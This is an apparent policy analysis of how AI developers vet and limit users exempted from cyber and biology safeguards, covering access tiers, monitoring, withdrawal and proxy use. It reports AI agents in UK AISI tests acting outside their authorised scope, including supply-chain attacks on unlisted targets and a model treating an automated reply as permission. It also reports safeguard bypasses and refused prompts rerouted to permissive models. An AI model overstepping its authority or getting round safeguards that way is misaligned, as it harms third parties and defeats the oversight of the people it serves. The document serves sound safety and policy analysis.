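A developer should therefore use evidence of competence to decide what work an applicant needs an exemption for, and give it little weight as evidence of good character. In 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of working scientists for work that could support biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Those scientists would probably have passed any test of skill.

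### Intent

Vetting cannot establish what a person intends. Programs ask applicants to describe their work, confirm that they have permission for it and accept terms that forbid misuse. A reviewer can compare the description with the applicant's past work, which can expose careless lies. But someone who plans to do real research and misuse part of it can pass this check by describing the real research truthfully.

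The cases of the banned scientists show that even a large amount of evidence may not establish whether someone intends harm. Singh reports that one of them, who was working on bird flu outside the US, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The planned experiments concerned how the virus adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. Such research can help scientists recognise a natural strain that could cause a pandemic, but it could also help someone create one. Anthropic investigated this case and four others and said it couldn't "assert that they intended harm".

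These cases were not isolated. Anthropic found about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use and was again uncertain about intent, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of these people held exemptions. But if a developer can't determine a scientist's intent after reading their messages, a reviewer is unlikely to determine it from an application form.

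Anthropic banned the five groups of accounts anyway. It could observe the work and the attempts to hide its purpose, and it judged those without having to prove a motive. A program can judge exempt users the same way if it keeps monitoring them. Asking applicants to sign a statement of intent still has some value, because some people won't sign a false one, and a false one gives the developer clear grounds for ending access later.

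### Most rejected applicants would be legitimate

Even accurate vetting makes many mistakes when malicious applicants are rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a program and 10 of them are malicious. The checks reject 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the legitimate ones. These numbers are invented because no developer has published real ones.

| Invented example | Legitimate | Malicious | Total |
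|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | about 500 | 9 | about 509 |
| Admitted | about 9,490 | 1 | about 9,491 |

About 98% of the rejections (500 out of 509) are mistakes. The checks are still useful, since they cut the share of malicious people from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 9,500 members. But a rejection is weak evidence that someone is malicious. It raises the probability from 0.1% to about 1.8%, so if a developer shared its rejections with other companies as warnings, most of the warnings would be false.

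An appeals process could correct wrongful rejections, but it would also admit some malicious applicants. If everyone appeals and reviewers judge 90% of appeals correctly, they restore access to about 450 legitimate applicants. They also admit, on average, 0.9 of the nine malicious ones, which nearly doubles the number of malicious users in the program. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the subject. It probably is for ordinary malware analysis, but the developer might reasonably refuse it for work on making viruses more transmissible.

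Repeated applications have a similar effect. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber program try again after seven days. If a malicious applicant had an independent 10% chance each time, five attempts would give him a 41% chance of admission (1 − 0.9⁵), and about four of the original ten would get in. Real attempts aren't independent, because a reviewer can look at the earlier application. A reviewer can't do that if the applicant returns under another name, so identity checks help the rest of the vetting work, even though they can't establish motives.

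The example also assumes that malicious applicants are interchangeable. The checks would probably stop the careless ones, and those who got through would tend to be the best prepared. Cutting the number of malicious members by 90% would therefore cut the danger by less than 90%. A developer could partly measure this effect by submitting crude and elaborate false applications itself.

### Laboratories, DNA orders and banks

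Older screening systems have faced the same difficulties. In the United States, anyone who works with select agents, which are pathogens and toxins the government lists as dangerous, must pass a security risk assessment. The FBI checks the person's details and fingerprints against criminal, immigration and other databases for specific disqualifying facts, including a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use and membership of a terrorist group. Approval lasts at most three years. The assessment confirms identity and searches a person's record, but it doesn't test intent.

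Congress created the system after someone mailed letters containing anthrax in autumn 2001, killing five people and sickening 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory for about two decades. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from, so his guilt is still somewhat disputed.

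If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker had a genuine identity, the right employer, exceptional skill and a legitimate project. A search for criminal convictions would probably not have stopped him, and Ivins kept working at the laboratory for years after the new assessments began. In 2011, a panel of behavioural experts concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from his security clearance if the Army had known about it. Regulators have since required laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to assess staff's suitability before giving them access, and to keep assessing it afterwards.

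An AI developer can't easily copy that remedy. A laboratory's managers see their staff every week and can notice when someone behaves strangely. A developer may never meet an approved scientist, but it can see every question the scientist asks, unless it has agreed to zero data retention.

Companies that make DNA to order screen the sequence and check that the buyer exists, belongs to a real organisation and has a plausible use for a sequence of concern. In 2006 the British newspaper *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address. The fragment was far too short to be dangerous, but the supplier hadn't established who was buying it. In a more demanding test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with FBI approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

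The researchers disguised what they were ordering, so the result is better evidence about sequence screening than about customer checks. Still, no customer check stopped the orders at those 36 companies. The comparison with AI is imperfect. A DNA supplier can inspect the exact product before shipping it, while an AI developer approves a customer without knowing what they will later ask. But the developer can end an exemption at any time, whereas the supplier can't recall DNA it has shipped.

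Buyers can also divide their orders among suppliers so that none sees anything alarming. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report that warns of the same problem across AI models, DNA suppliers and sellers of materials. Each company sees something ambiguous, and the pattern becomes clear only if somebody combines their records. A single developer's vetting can't do that, however careful it is. In the invented example, someone whom one developer rejects becomes a new applicant at the next.

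Banks' customer checks are the closest model for the AI programs. Helton divides them into three parts: confirming who the customer is, learning what that customer's normal activity looks like, and applying closer scrutiny and monitoring to risky customers. The last two continue after the account opens, so banks don't rely on the identity check to judge what a customer intends.

Even the identity check often fails when it depends on intermediaries. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. They posed as consultants and asked for companies whose owners would be hard to trace. Among the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no documents. The companies these firms create can open bank accounts, and could also apply for exemptions.

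Monitoring has not solved the problem for banks either. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. These figures can't be carried over to a biology program with a few hundred laboratories, because money laundering is far more common than biological misuse and a launderer has to keep moving money. A similar record would be alarming in such a program, though, since one missed case might be a catastrophe.

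### Who lacks the accepted proofs

The people whom vetting wrongly rejects are unlikely to be a random 5%. An independent researcher has no employer to confirm their work, and a small firm may have no accreditation. Cost and location can also exclude people. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a certified physical key, and Daybreak isn't available in every region, according to its troubleshooting guide. Anthropic accepts identity documents from "most countries", according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*, so some applicants have no acceptable document.

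Some applicants also face doubts about their government. In October 2026 Anthropic listed an organisation's legal and regulatory environment among the factors it considers. This concern is reasonable when a government can demand a company's passwords. But the company can't remove that risk by improving its own security, and an honest defender in such a country may face more attacks than one in a richer country.

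Rejected applicants often can't find out what went wrong. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy keeps malicious applicants from learning which check they failed. But if most rejections are mistakes, as in the invented example, it also keeps that information from hundreds of legitimate applicants for every few malicious ones. Errors also happen after admission. OpenAI acknowledged that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

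The harm done by wrongly rejecting an applicant depends on what the public safeguards block. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them, found significant refusal rates on routine biology tasks. Refusals depended on the wording of the request, so a keyword could block a harmless task while a hazard hidden in a protein file went unnoticed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports more favourable results on a different benchmark, where almost every model answered almost every harmless question and the lowest score was 75%. Being outside a program may therefore matter little to a scientist who asks ordinary questions but a great deal to one whose agents run long tasks on pathogen data.

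Developers reply that automated checks and lower tiers let them admit people whom a traditional review would ignore. One case offers some evidence for this. Claude refused to help the writer who runs AppSec Santa, a one-person publication on application security, analyse a worm that had attacked AI coding tools. He applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at noon, citing his published work, and received approval at 3:27 pm the same day. Claude then answered a question of the same kind.

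Helton also got approval within days, but he thought the process "wasn't exactly robust". He reports that Claude then wrote ransomware for him, which the program prohibits. Quick approval helps access but doesn't show that the vetting is accurate. Both men applied in spring 2026, when the program had a single level. Both already published security work under their own names, so an unknown researcher might have had a very different experience.

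In October, Anthropic aimed to answer all applications within seven business days. It has since set separate targets of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, where reviews are running late. Individuals can get only Defense Access, so the reply is convincing for everyday defensive work but much weaker for an independent expert who needs to develop exploits. Neither company has published how many applicants it rejects, or its rejection rates by country or size of organisation, so outsiders can't tell whether access has become fairer as well as faster.

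Biologists have no equivalent of the individual tier. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind SecureBio's benchmark, says there is little guidance on controlled access for verified researchers and that most policies assume a model is either public or private. Steph Guerra of RAND favours defining precisely who counts as a legitimate user and then giving those people the most powerful tools. In an interview with RAND, she pointed to human genome data, which researchers can use under managed-access rules that protect privacy. That precedent helps in deciding who should qualify, but the main danger with genome data is a breach of privacy, so a mistaken approval does less harm than it could with a pathogen.

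### Whether open-weight models make vetting pointless

Another objection is that vetting doesn't matter if an attacker can download a capable model and remove its safeguards. Once someone has the model's files, the developer can't ask for identification or withdraw access. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models in 2026 and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She said removing the safeguards was trivial, cheap and within reach of many capable actors.

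Many people have already removed open-weight models' tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists more than 8,000 under "abliterated", the term for models altered in this way, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The number includes many variants and small models, so it is a better measure of how common the practice is than of how dangerous it is. Developers also do little to assess the risk beforehand. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found only one that met all four of the evaluation practices they propose.

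People switch models when a safeguard stops them. The resale platform in the chikungunya case automatically sent prompts that Claude had rejected to models with more permissive safeguards. Legitimate users do the same. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents, closed models blocked its attempts at reverse engineering, so it used open-weight models instead.

Supporters of vetting reply that downloadable models are not as good as the ones behind the checks. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight model Kimi K3, says the model still trails the best ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Removing safeguards may widen the gap. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes removal as uncertain for the largest models and says it often makes them worse. This only partly conflicts with Guerra's finding, because removing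 a safeguard can be cheap and still damage the model.

This reply is stronger the further closed models are ahead of open-weight ones. SecureBio estimates that they are only about four months ahead and concludes that even the most robust safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This is too pessimistic about the newest models, because each new generation can renew the lead, and an attacker who needs an ability found only in the latest closed model still has to get past its developer. But it is a good reason to relax vetting for a closed model once an open-weight model can do everything it can, since a demanding application process would then mostly burden honest users. The lead may be longer or shorter than four months in virology or exploit development, so developers would need to measure it in each field before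 relaxing their checks.

In the bird flu case, Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its more capable models, but he or she carried on with weaker ones. The restriction limited the quality of the help without preventing the project.

RAND (2026) concludes that restrictions on access need support from other measures. It proposes nine measures, including managed access to sensitive AI systems, safeguards for open models, screening of people who buy biological materials, and real-time monitoring. It expects restrictions to work best against individuals with few resources, while states and well-funded groups are more likely to respond to a high chance of being caught. Vetting is also better suited to stopping such individuals than states, since a state's scientists can pass it with truthful documents. But vetting would not stop an individual if an open-weight model were good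 enough for his purpose. Someone would have to notice when he tried to buy the materials.

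## Limiting, ending and withdrawing access

Vetting can't establish what an approved person will do later, so developers also restrict what each exemption covers and keep the right to withdraw it. They can limit an exemption to particular people, one organisation, one account, certain models, a subject, a purpose or a period of time. These limits matter most when vetting has failed, because they determine how much a dishonest user or someone with a stolen account can do before the developer notices.

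### The limits in Anthropic's cyber program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has a published rule for each of these except time.

| Limit | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Up to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, all from the team named in the application; no default cap for Defense Access | Software counts the users; the customer promises to choose the right ones |
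| Organisation | Approval covers one organisation on Anthropic's systems, even if the same company has several | Software |
| Account | An administrator assigns the exemption to a workspace or a role | Software |
| Model | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Software |
| Subject | Only the cyber safeguards change | Classifiers for biology and other subjects, which stay on |
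| Purpose | Authorised work on the organisation's own systems, unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients | Mostly a promise |
| Time | No published end date | Nothing |

A workspace is a section of a customer's account on Claude Console, with its own users and settings. An administrator can't give the exemption to the default workspace, so nobody gets it just by joining the company. On Claude Enterprise, the administrator instead creates a custom role for the approved users. The cheaper Team plan has no way to separate users like this, so a Defense Access approval applies to all of them. Anthropic advises customers to exempt only people who do security work, but a company on the Team plan can do that only by keeping everyone else out of its account.

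Anthropic's limit of 75 users counts every administrator of the organisation, including those who do no testing. A firm with 70 testers and eight such administrators therefore has 78 users, and all its workspaces lose the exemption until the number falls to 75. A firm that adds somebody during an emergency could lose the exemption while it still needs it. But the rule also gives customers a good reason to have few administrators, whose accounts are the most useful to steal.

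The limit on subjects also reduces the harm if Anthropic approves the wrong person for Specialized Access. That person could use the model to attack computer systems with far fewer restrictions, but the classifiers that apply to the public would still screen their questions about growing pathogens.

OpenAI limits access by workspace or API project, both of which are subdivisions of a customer's account. In Codex, its coding tool, members must also turn on a Daybreak switch before making a request. The standard safeguards apply whenever the switch is off, so members can keep those safeguards for routine work. The switch works well against accidents but does little if an account is stolen, because the thief can turn it on.

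### Limits that depend on the customer's word

Software can check which workspace a request came from, but it can't tell who owns the system the user wants to attack. Suppose the small testing firm from earlier has approval only for work on its own systems, and one of its testers uploads a client's code. The tester, workspace and model are all approved, so Anthropic would have to notice a clue in the files, such as the client's name, to discover that the firm had exceeded its approval.

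Organisations with Red Team Access attest that they restrict which outside systems their computers can contact. Their own network equipment enforces this restriction, and Anthropic has only their word that the equipment is there and works. It also has only their word for background checks and company-controlled devices.

An administrator can also add people after approval without a new application. For the two higher tiers, they must belong to the team named in the application, but Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams only for the team's name, leader and approximate size. It would be hard to tell from these details whether an added person belongs to the team. A full list of names would make this easier to check, though the customer would have to update it whenever somebody joined or left.

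### Expiring keys and open-ended exemptions

Until 15 December 2026, exempt Claude Console workspaces with Defense Access can use only API keys that expire within seven days. From that date they can't use API keys at all, and members also need phishing-resistant sign-in. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation. With this method, a customer's software proves its identity through a system the customer already runs and receives a temporary credential, so it holds no long-lived secret that could be stolen.

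Anthropic requires API keys to be turned off in workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access, but it also asks applicants for those tiers to attest that they replace their keys at least every seven days. The two requirements would be compatible if the attestation covers keys that the organisation uses elsewhere, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does.

When a key expires, the organisation keeps its exemption and creates a new key to continue using it. A seven-day key stolen at a random point in its life will work for another three and a half days on average. Short-lived keys don't help against a thief who has taken over an administrator's account, who can also create new keys.

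How much protection a key's short lifetime gives also depends on the attack. In 2025 Anthropic expected AI models to contribute to biological and similar weapons mostly by helping with slow processes that require repeated interactions. A key that expired after a few days would interrupt an attacker who needed that kind of help, but someone who wants a working exploit may need only an afternoon. The expiry rule is part of the cyber program, where it probably gives less protection per stolen key than it would in biology.

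Neither Anthropic's cyber rules nor OpenAI's biology terms set an end date for exemptions or an interval after which the developer must vet a member again. OpenAI mentions an "access period" in its biology application but doesn't specify its length. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time during that period.

By comparison, US approval to handle select agents lasts at most three years, after which the person needs a new security risk assessment. The laboratory's registration also lasts at most three years. A researcher might therefore need a new federal check to keep working with a virus, while her institution's permission to ask an AI model about it continued indefinitely.

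Approved organisations get new owners, hire new people and start new projects. OpenAI requires biology customers to report material changes, but some will forget and a dishonest one won't want to. If, for illustration, 10% of approved organisations went through an important change each year without reporting it, 27% of the approvals would rest on outdated information after three years (1 − 0.9³) and 41% after five. Annual vetting would keep the figure at or below 10% if reviewers found the changes.

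Regular vetting also takes time that reviewers may not have. If 2,000 organisations each needed a review every year, a developer would have to complete about eight more every working day. Anthropic is already missing its two-week target for Red Team applications. If an approval expired during an attack, defenders would lose a tool they relied on. A sensible compromise would be an automated check of business registers every year and a full review every three years, begun well before the old approval expires.

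Individual Daybreak members must keep meeting some of OpenAI's conditions, including having a suitable plan and hardware security keys. Software can easily detect when a member cancels their subscription, but not when they leave the security job described in their application, which is more relevant to whether the exemption is still justified.

New models raise the same difficulty as new employees. Anthropic's approval covers eligible models from certain versions onwards, so a member can apparently receive a more capable model without another review. The list of eligible models already includes Mythos 5.2. OpenAI was more cautious with its GPT‑6.2 models, for which Daybreak Blue approval isn't enough.

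### How developers detect misuse

Developers detect misuse mainly by examining what exempt users ask. Automated systems flag suspicious conversations, and Anthropic's cyber program requires by default that people be able to review those flags. A reviewer can compare a conversation with the purpose the customer described when applying. A narrow purpose limits the exemption and also makes this comparison more accurate. If a laboratory is approved to develop diagnostics, a series of questions about making a virus more transmissible clearly falls outside its purpose. Misuse is much harder to recognize at a university approved for biomedical research in general, because almost any question fits that description.

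This kind of review needs stored conversations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company acknowledged "real costs" to its relations with customers when it began requiring 30 days of retention for Fable 5, but said that it needed the data to research and counter jailbreaks. An exempt user doesn't need a jailbreak, so retention is mainly useful there because reviewers can look at many requests together and see where a long project is going, even though each question may appear ordinary.

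Thirty days may be too short for that. If an attacker spread his questions evenly over three months, a reviewer looking at the last 30 days would see about a third of them, unless the developer had kept flagged conversations for longer.

Under zero data retention, a developer can still run classifiers while the model is answering, and the model can still refuse. But nobody can review old conversations after a new warning, run a better detector on past requests or reconstruct what a thief obtained. The developer also lacks records that could clear an honest user of a false accusation.

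Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer catches half of all misuse in time when it stores data and a tenth when it doesn't. Without stored data, the share it misses rises from 50% to 90%, so by the earlier formula the same users would produce 1.8 times as many uncaught cases. This is why zero data retention is a second exemption that weakens the controls meant to compensate for the first.

Anthropic nevertheless lets customers with an existing exemption from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models use every model in the cyber program without retention, as long as the work is internal. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, only these customers can currently join. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety flags, so under its rules Anthropic can't admit customers who would be subject to that review, even if they are willing to be monitored.

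OpenAI does not give Daybreak members zero data retention by default either.

### What happens when a developer suspects misuse

A developer that suspects misuse can restrict a user's access without closing the account. In its 2025 exemptions for biology, Anthropic reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on if it identified potential misuse or a breach of the exemption's scope. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the company trained GPT‑6 Astra so that it can make the model refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. These measures suit uncertain cases because the user can continue ordinary work during an investigation.

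Both companies can also end an exemption at their sole discretion. Anthropic says it may review, narrow or withdraw cyber access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend or terminate access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary to protect its services "or its business", even if the customer has broken no rule. OpenAI can also change the terms by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the program.

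OpenAI's biology customers must report misuse, a compromised account, suspected unauthorised access or any breach of the terms within 24 hours. The wording doesn't make clear whether the 24 hours begin when the incident happens or when the customer discovers it. If they begin when it happens, a university that discovers a theft three days later has already missed the deadline.

Customers also have a reason not to report incidents. Reporting one promptly gives OpenAI a reason to suspend the customer, who may also have to cover third-party claims. A customer who stays silent breaks the contract but may never be caught. OpenAI could encourage honest reporting by promising that customers who report quickly and cooperate will normally regain access, but its published terms contain no such promise.

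### Notice, reasons and appeals

Neither Anthropic's cyber rules nor OpenAI's biology terms provide for advance notice that access will be withdrawn, a statement of reasons or an appeal. OpenAI has an appeals process for deactivated accounts, but it isn't clear that this process applies to someone who loses only an exemption, since their account still works.

Two unverified complaints on OpenAI's community forum describe problems with losing access. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a member wrote that OpenAI emailed him in July 2026 to say it had removed his access because he no longer had an eligible paid plan. This told him what to fix, but the verification page then kept asking him to retry. He was told in the email to contact support about errors, but support said it couldn't override the result. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a member reported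 losing access one day after receiving it, with no explanation, and another user replied with the same problem. These cases resemble the technical fault that OpenAI acknowledged, and show why even an automated removal needs a person who can correct it.

Advance notice of withdrawal would be a bad idea in serious cases, since a malicious user could spend the notice period getting the answers they still need. But this doesn't justify withholding an explanation afterwards. A developer could suspend the exemption immediately, tell the user which rule or condition was involved without revealing how its detectors work, and have someone who didn't make the decision review it. US rules on select agents provide for a written appeal when the government revokes a person's approval, so security and a right of appeal are compatible even for dangerous pathogens.

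Quick suspension also has limits. The user keeps any exploit or laboratory plan the model has already provided, and can share it or finish the work with another model. Withdrawing the exemption therefore does almost nothing to stop someone who already has the answer they wanted, and is most useful when the user still needs many more answers.

### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Approved users can also lose access even if nobody suspects them of wrongdoing. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, it received a US government order under export control rules. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

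Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order applied immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its vetting of Mythos partners didn't solve this problem, because checking that a company is legitimate doesn't establish each employee's nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need nationality checks.

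The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards in the same way. Anthropic, whose product was at stake, replied that many less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

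A group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, after the government approved it on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) gives about 100 organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, when Anthropic was still working with it to restore Mythos 5 to other partners in the United States and abroad. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

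The less restricted model was restored before the public one, but only for organisations the government had approved. This order makes sense if the aim was to help defenders of critical systems quickly. It also meant that a Glasswing partner abroad had to wait longer than a similar organisation in the United States, even though Anthropic had vetted the partner and it had done nothing wrong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. It also promised to cooperate more closely with the government, including by giving it early access to future models and reports of malicious activity. In its letter of 30 June, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose licensing requirements if Anthropic didn't meet its commitments or circumstances changed (Cybersecurity News, 2026). *US lifts restrictions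 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT‑5.6 to vetted partners.

Anthropic objected to the procedure as well as the decision. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and Anthropic argued that the power to block unsafe models should come with a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. Members of its cyber program could reasonably ask Anthropic for something similar. A government can stop a product everywhere, while someone Anthropic removes can apply to another developer. But a security firm that has built its work around Mythos would have much the same trouble if either suddenly withdrew access.

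### When the model exceeds the user's authority

All these limits assume that the approved user decides what happens. An AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, makes many decisions without asking the user who agreed to the program's terms. An honest user who gives an agent a permitted task may later find that it attacked something outside the agreed scope.

During cyber testing in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that AI agents had acted out of scope in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 such actions across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT‑5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. AISI declared a security incident and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Few users could have a stronger claim to approval than a government institute that tests AI models, but AISI's authority to run the tests did not keep the agents within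 scope.

AISI later tested GPT‑6 Astra with the cyber classifiers off, in a simulation that couldn't affect real systems. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside its task. The rate was 6.3% for GPT‑5.6 Sol and zero for GPT‑5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

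Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An exempt user who sets up an agent to run overnight might well use a similar automatic reply without intending to approve an attack.

OpenAI reported from its own evaluations that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. AISI's result suggests the opposite for this type of attack. AISI's test is narrower but independent, and it is closer to an exempt user's situation because the classifiers were off. It doesn't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary work, since AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for this kind of failure. The model may also have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. OpenAI designed its standard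 safeguards to block such attacks, and Daybreak doesn't necessarily remove all of them.

OpenAI forbids Daybreak members from exceeding their authorisation, but that rule can only influence the person who accepted it. Preventing an agent from exceeding its authorisation requires technical limits, such as an isolated test environment and a network that blocks connections to unapproved systems. Anthropic asks organisations to attest to outbound network controls for Red Team and Specialized Access. It doesn't ask this of Defense Access members, who can also use Mythos models, although more of the classifiers remain on for them. AISI also thinks isolation and monitoring may be necessary, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping test environments.

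## Account sharing, resale and proxy use

In proxy use, someone the developer never vetted benefits from an exemption through an approved user's account or service, whereas an agent that exceeds its instructions is still working for an approved user. The approved user sometimes arranges the proxy use and sometimes doesn't know about it, so a control that stops account theft may not stop a user from renting out his own account.

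| Route | Does the approved user know? | Main control | Signal it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague borrows an account | Yes | A separate account for each person, with sign-in tied to a device or physical key | Overlapping sessions, or an unfamiliar device |
| Someone steals a customer's key | No | Short-lived credentials and leak monitoring | Requests from a new network, or a sudden change of subject |
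| A member resells access | Yes | Vetting, removal from the program and usage baselines | High volume at all hours on unrelated subjects |
| A vetted firm's product passes requests through | Yes, though the firm may not think of it as sharing | Separate approval of each product | Many writing styles and unrelated systems in one workspace |
| An approved person asks on another's behalf | Yes | Purpose limits and review of conversations | Perhaps only a question that doesn't fit the approved work |

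Borrowing an account is probably the most common route, and probably the least harmful because the borrower usually works for an organisation that the developer has checked. Seat caps encourage it, since a team that has filled its seats can't add anyone without removing someone else. The main damage is to the records, because any misuse by the borrower is logged as the account holder's.

Proxy use, where an approved user asks on someone else's behalf, is the hardest of the three to detect. Suppose an approved virologist gets a message from a former student, now at a start-up with no exemption, who can't get a virus to grow well. The virologist puts the question to the model and forwards the answer. She uses her own account, device and network, and she might have asked the same question for her own work. Scientists consult each other constantly, so a developer can't forbid this without forbidding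 ordinary collaboration.

Account sharing and proxy use can also occur together. A company might connect its exempt workspace to an assistant in its internal chat, so that 400 employees can send prompts through one approved account. Nobody has stolen or sold access, and to the developer the prompts appear to come from one customer who is following the rules.

According to *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of services that relay requests to AI models, OpenAI's terms forbid customers from sharing, renting or reselling accounts and from transferring API keys, but let them build products for their own end users. API customers therefore pass strangers' requests to the model as a normal part of their business. When a customer has an exemption, every end user may benefit from it, so exempt firms need stricter rules about their products than other customers do.

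### What an approved firm may do for its clients

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has such rules. A firm needs a second approval before it serves clients, and that approval covers one service or product at a time.

| Type | Who directs the model | What the client receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The firm's staff | Finished work that staff have reviewed, never raw output | Open to applications |
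| Constrained product | Software the firm built for defensive work | Results from the product, but no raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained product | The client, for example by typing prompts | Potentially anything the model writes | Not yet available |

A firm applying to offer a managed service must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers get. It must also name a security contact and the company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves clients without approval can be removed from the program and lose the exemption for its own work too.

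The program's exception for zero data retention doesn't cover client work. This restriction is sensible because Anthropic knows less about a firm's clients than about the firm, and stored conversations are its best way to check what the firm did for them.

In a managed service, an approved person uses the model on somebody else's behalf, as the virologist did. Anthropic permits this because the firm's staff decide what to ask and read the answer before the client does, a reason that holds only if they actually do both. The reports from Glasswing's partners averaged about 3,900 vulnerabilities each. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each finding, one report would take 650 hours, or about 16 working weeks. A firm with several large clients would be strongly tempted to check a sample and send the rest unchecked.

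Some companies can avoid proxy use by having the end user vetted. Customers of certain third-party platforms that run on Claude can apply for Defense or Red Team Access themselves, using a link from the platform. Anthropic also tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply, so they don't need to lend the firm an account.

### A dashboard that summarises findings

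Suppose a security firm uses Claude to scan its clients' code and shows the findings on a web dashboard. If its analysts run each scan, check the findings and post a report, the firm is providing a managed service and using the dashboard only to deliver the reports.

The firm then automates the process, so its software scans the code every night and the dashboard displays a summary that no employee has read. Without the staff review, this can't be a managed service. It might be a constrained product, but only if clients can't see raw output, a term that Anthropic's published guide doesn't define. If the dashboard shows a paragraph exactly as the model wrote it, that paragraph is hard to describe as anything but raw output, even if the firm calls it a summary. The firm would have a better case if its software extracted only the severity, the location and the type of repair, and put them into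 a fixed form. That design is also safer, because the form has no space for a working exploit.

Clients must also be unable to direct the model. If the firm adds a text box where they can ask about a finding, the dashboard becomes an unconstrained product, which Anthropic doesn't yet allow. It is less clear whether the firm could offer a menu of questions it has written, because the client would choose the question but not its wording. The firm should describe the menu in its application and wait for an answer.

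Even a dashboard without a prompt box or menu gives clients some influence, because they choose what it scans. A client who uploads another company's program will get a list of that company's weaknesses without typing a prompt. The firm must therefore check who owns the code, as it would before any other test. It should also expect that the model can treat text inside the files as instructions.

A testing firm with Red Team Access can't build exploit development into the dashboard, because the constrained category covers only defensive work under Defense Access. If a client wants proof that a flaw is real, the firm's own testers have to produce it under an approved managed service.

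### Evidence from stolen keys and resold accounts

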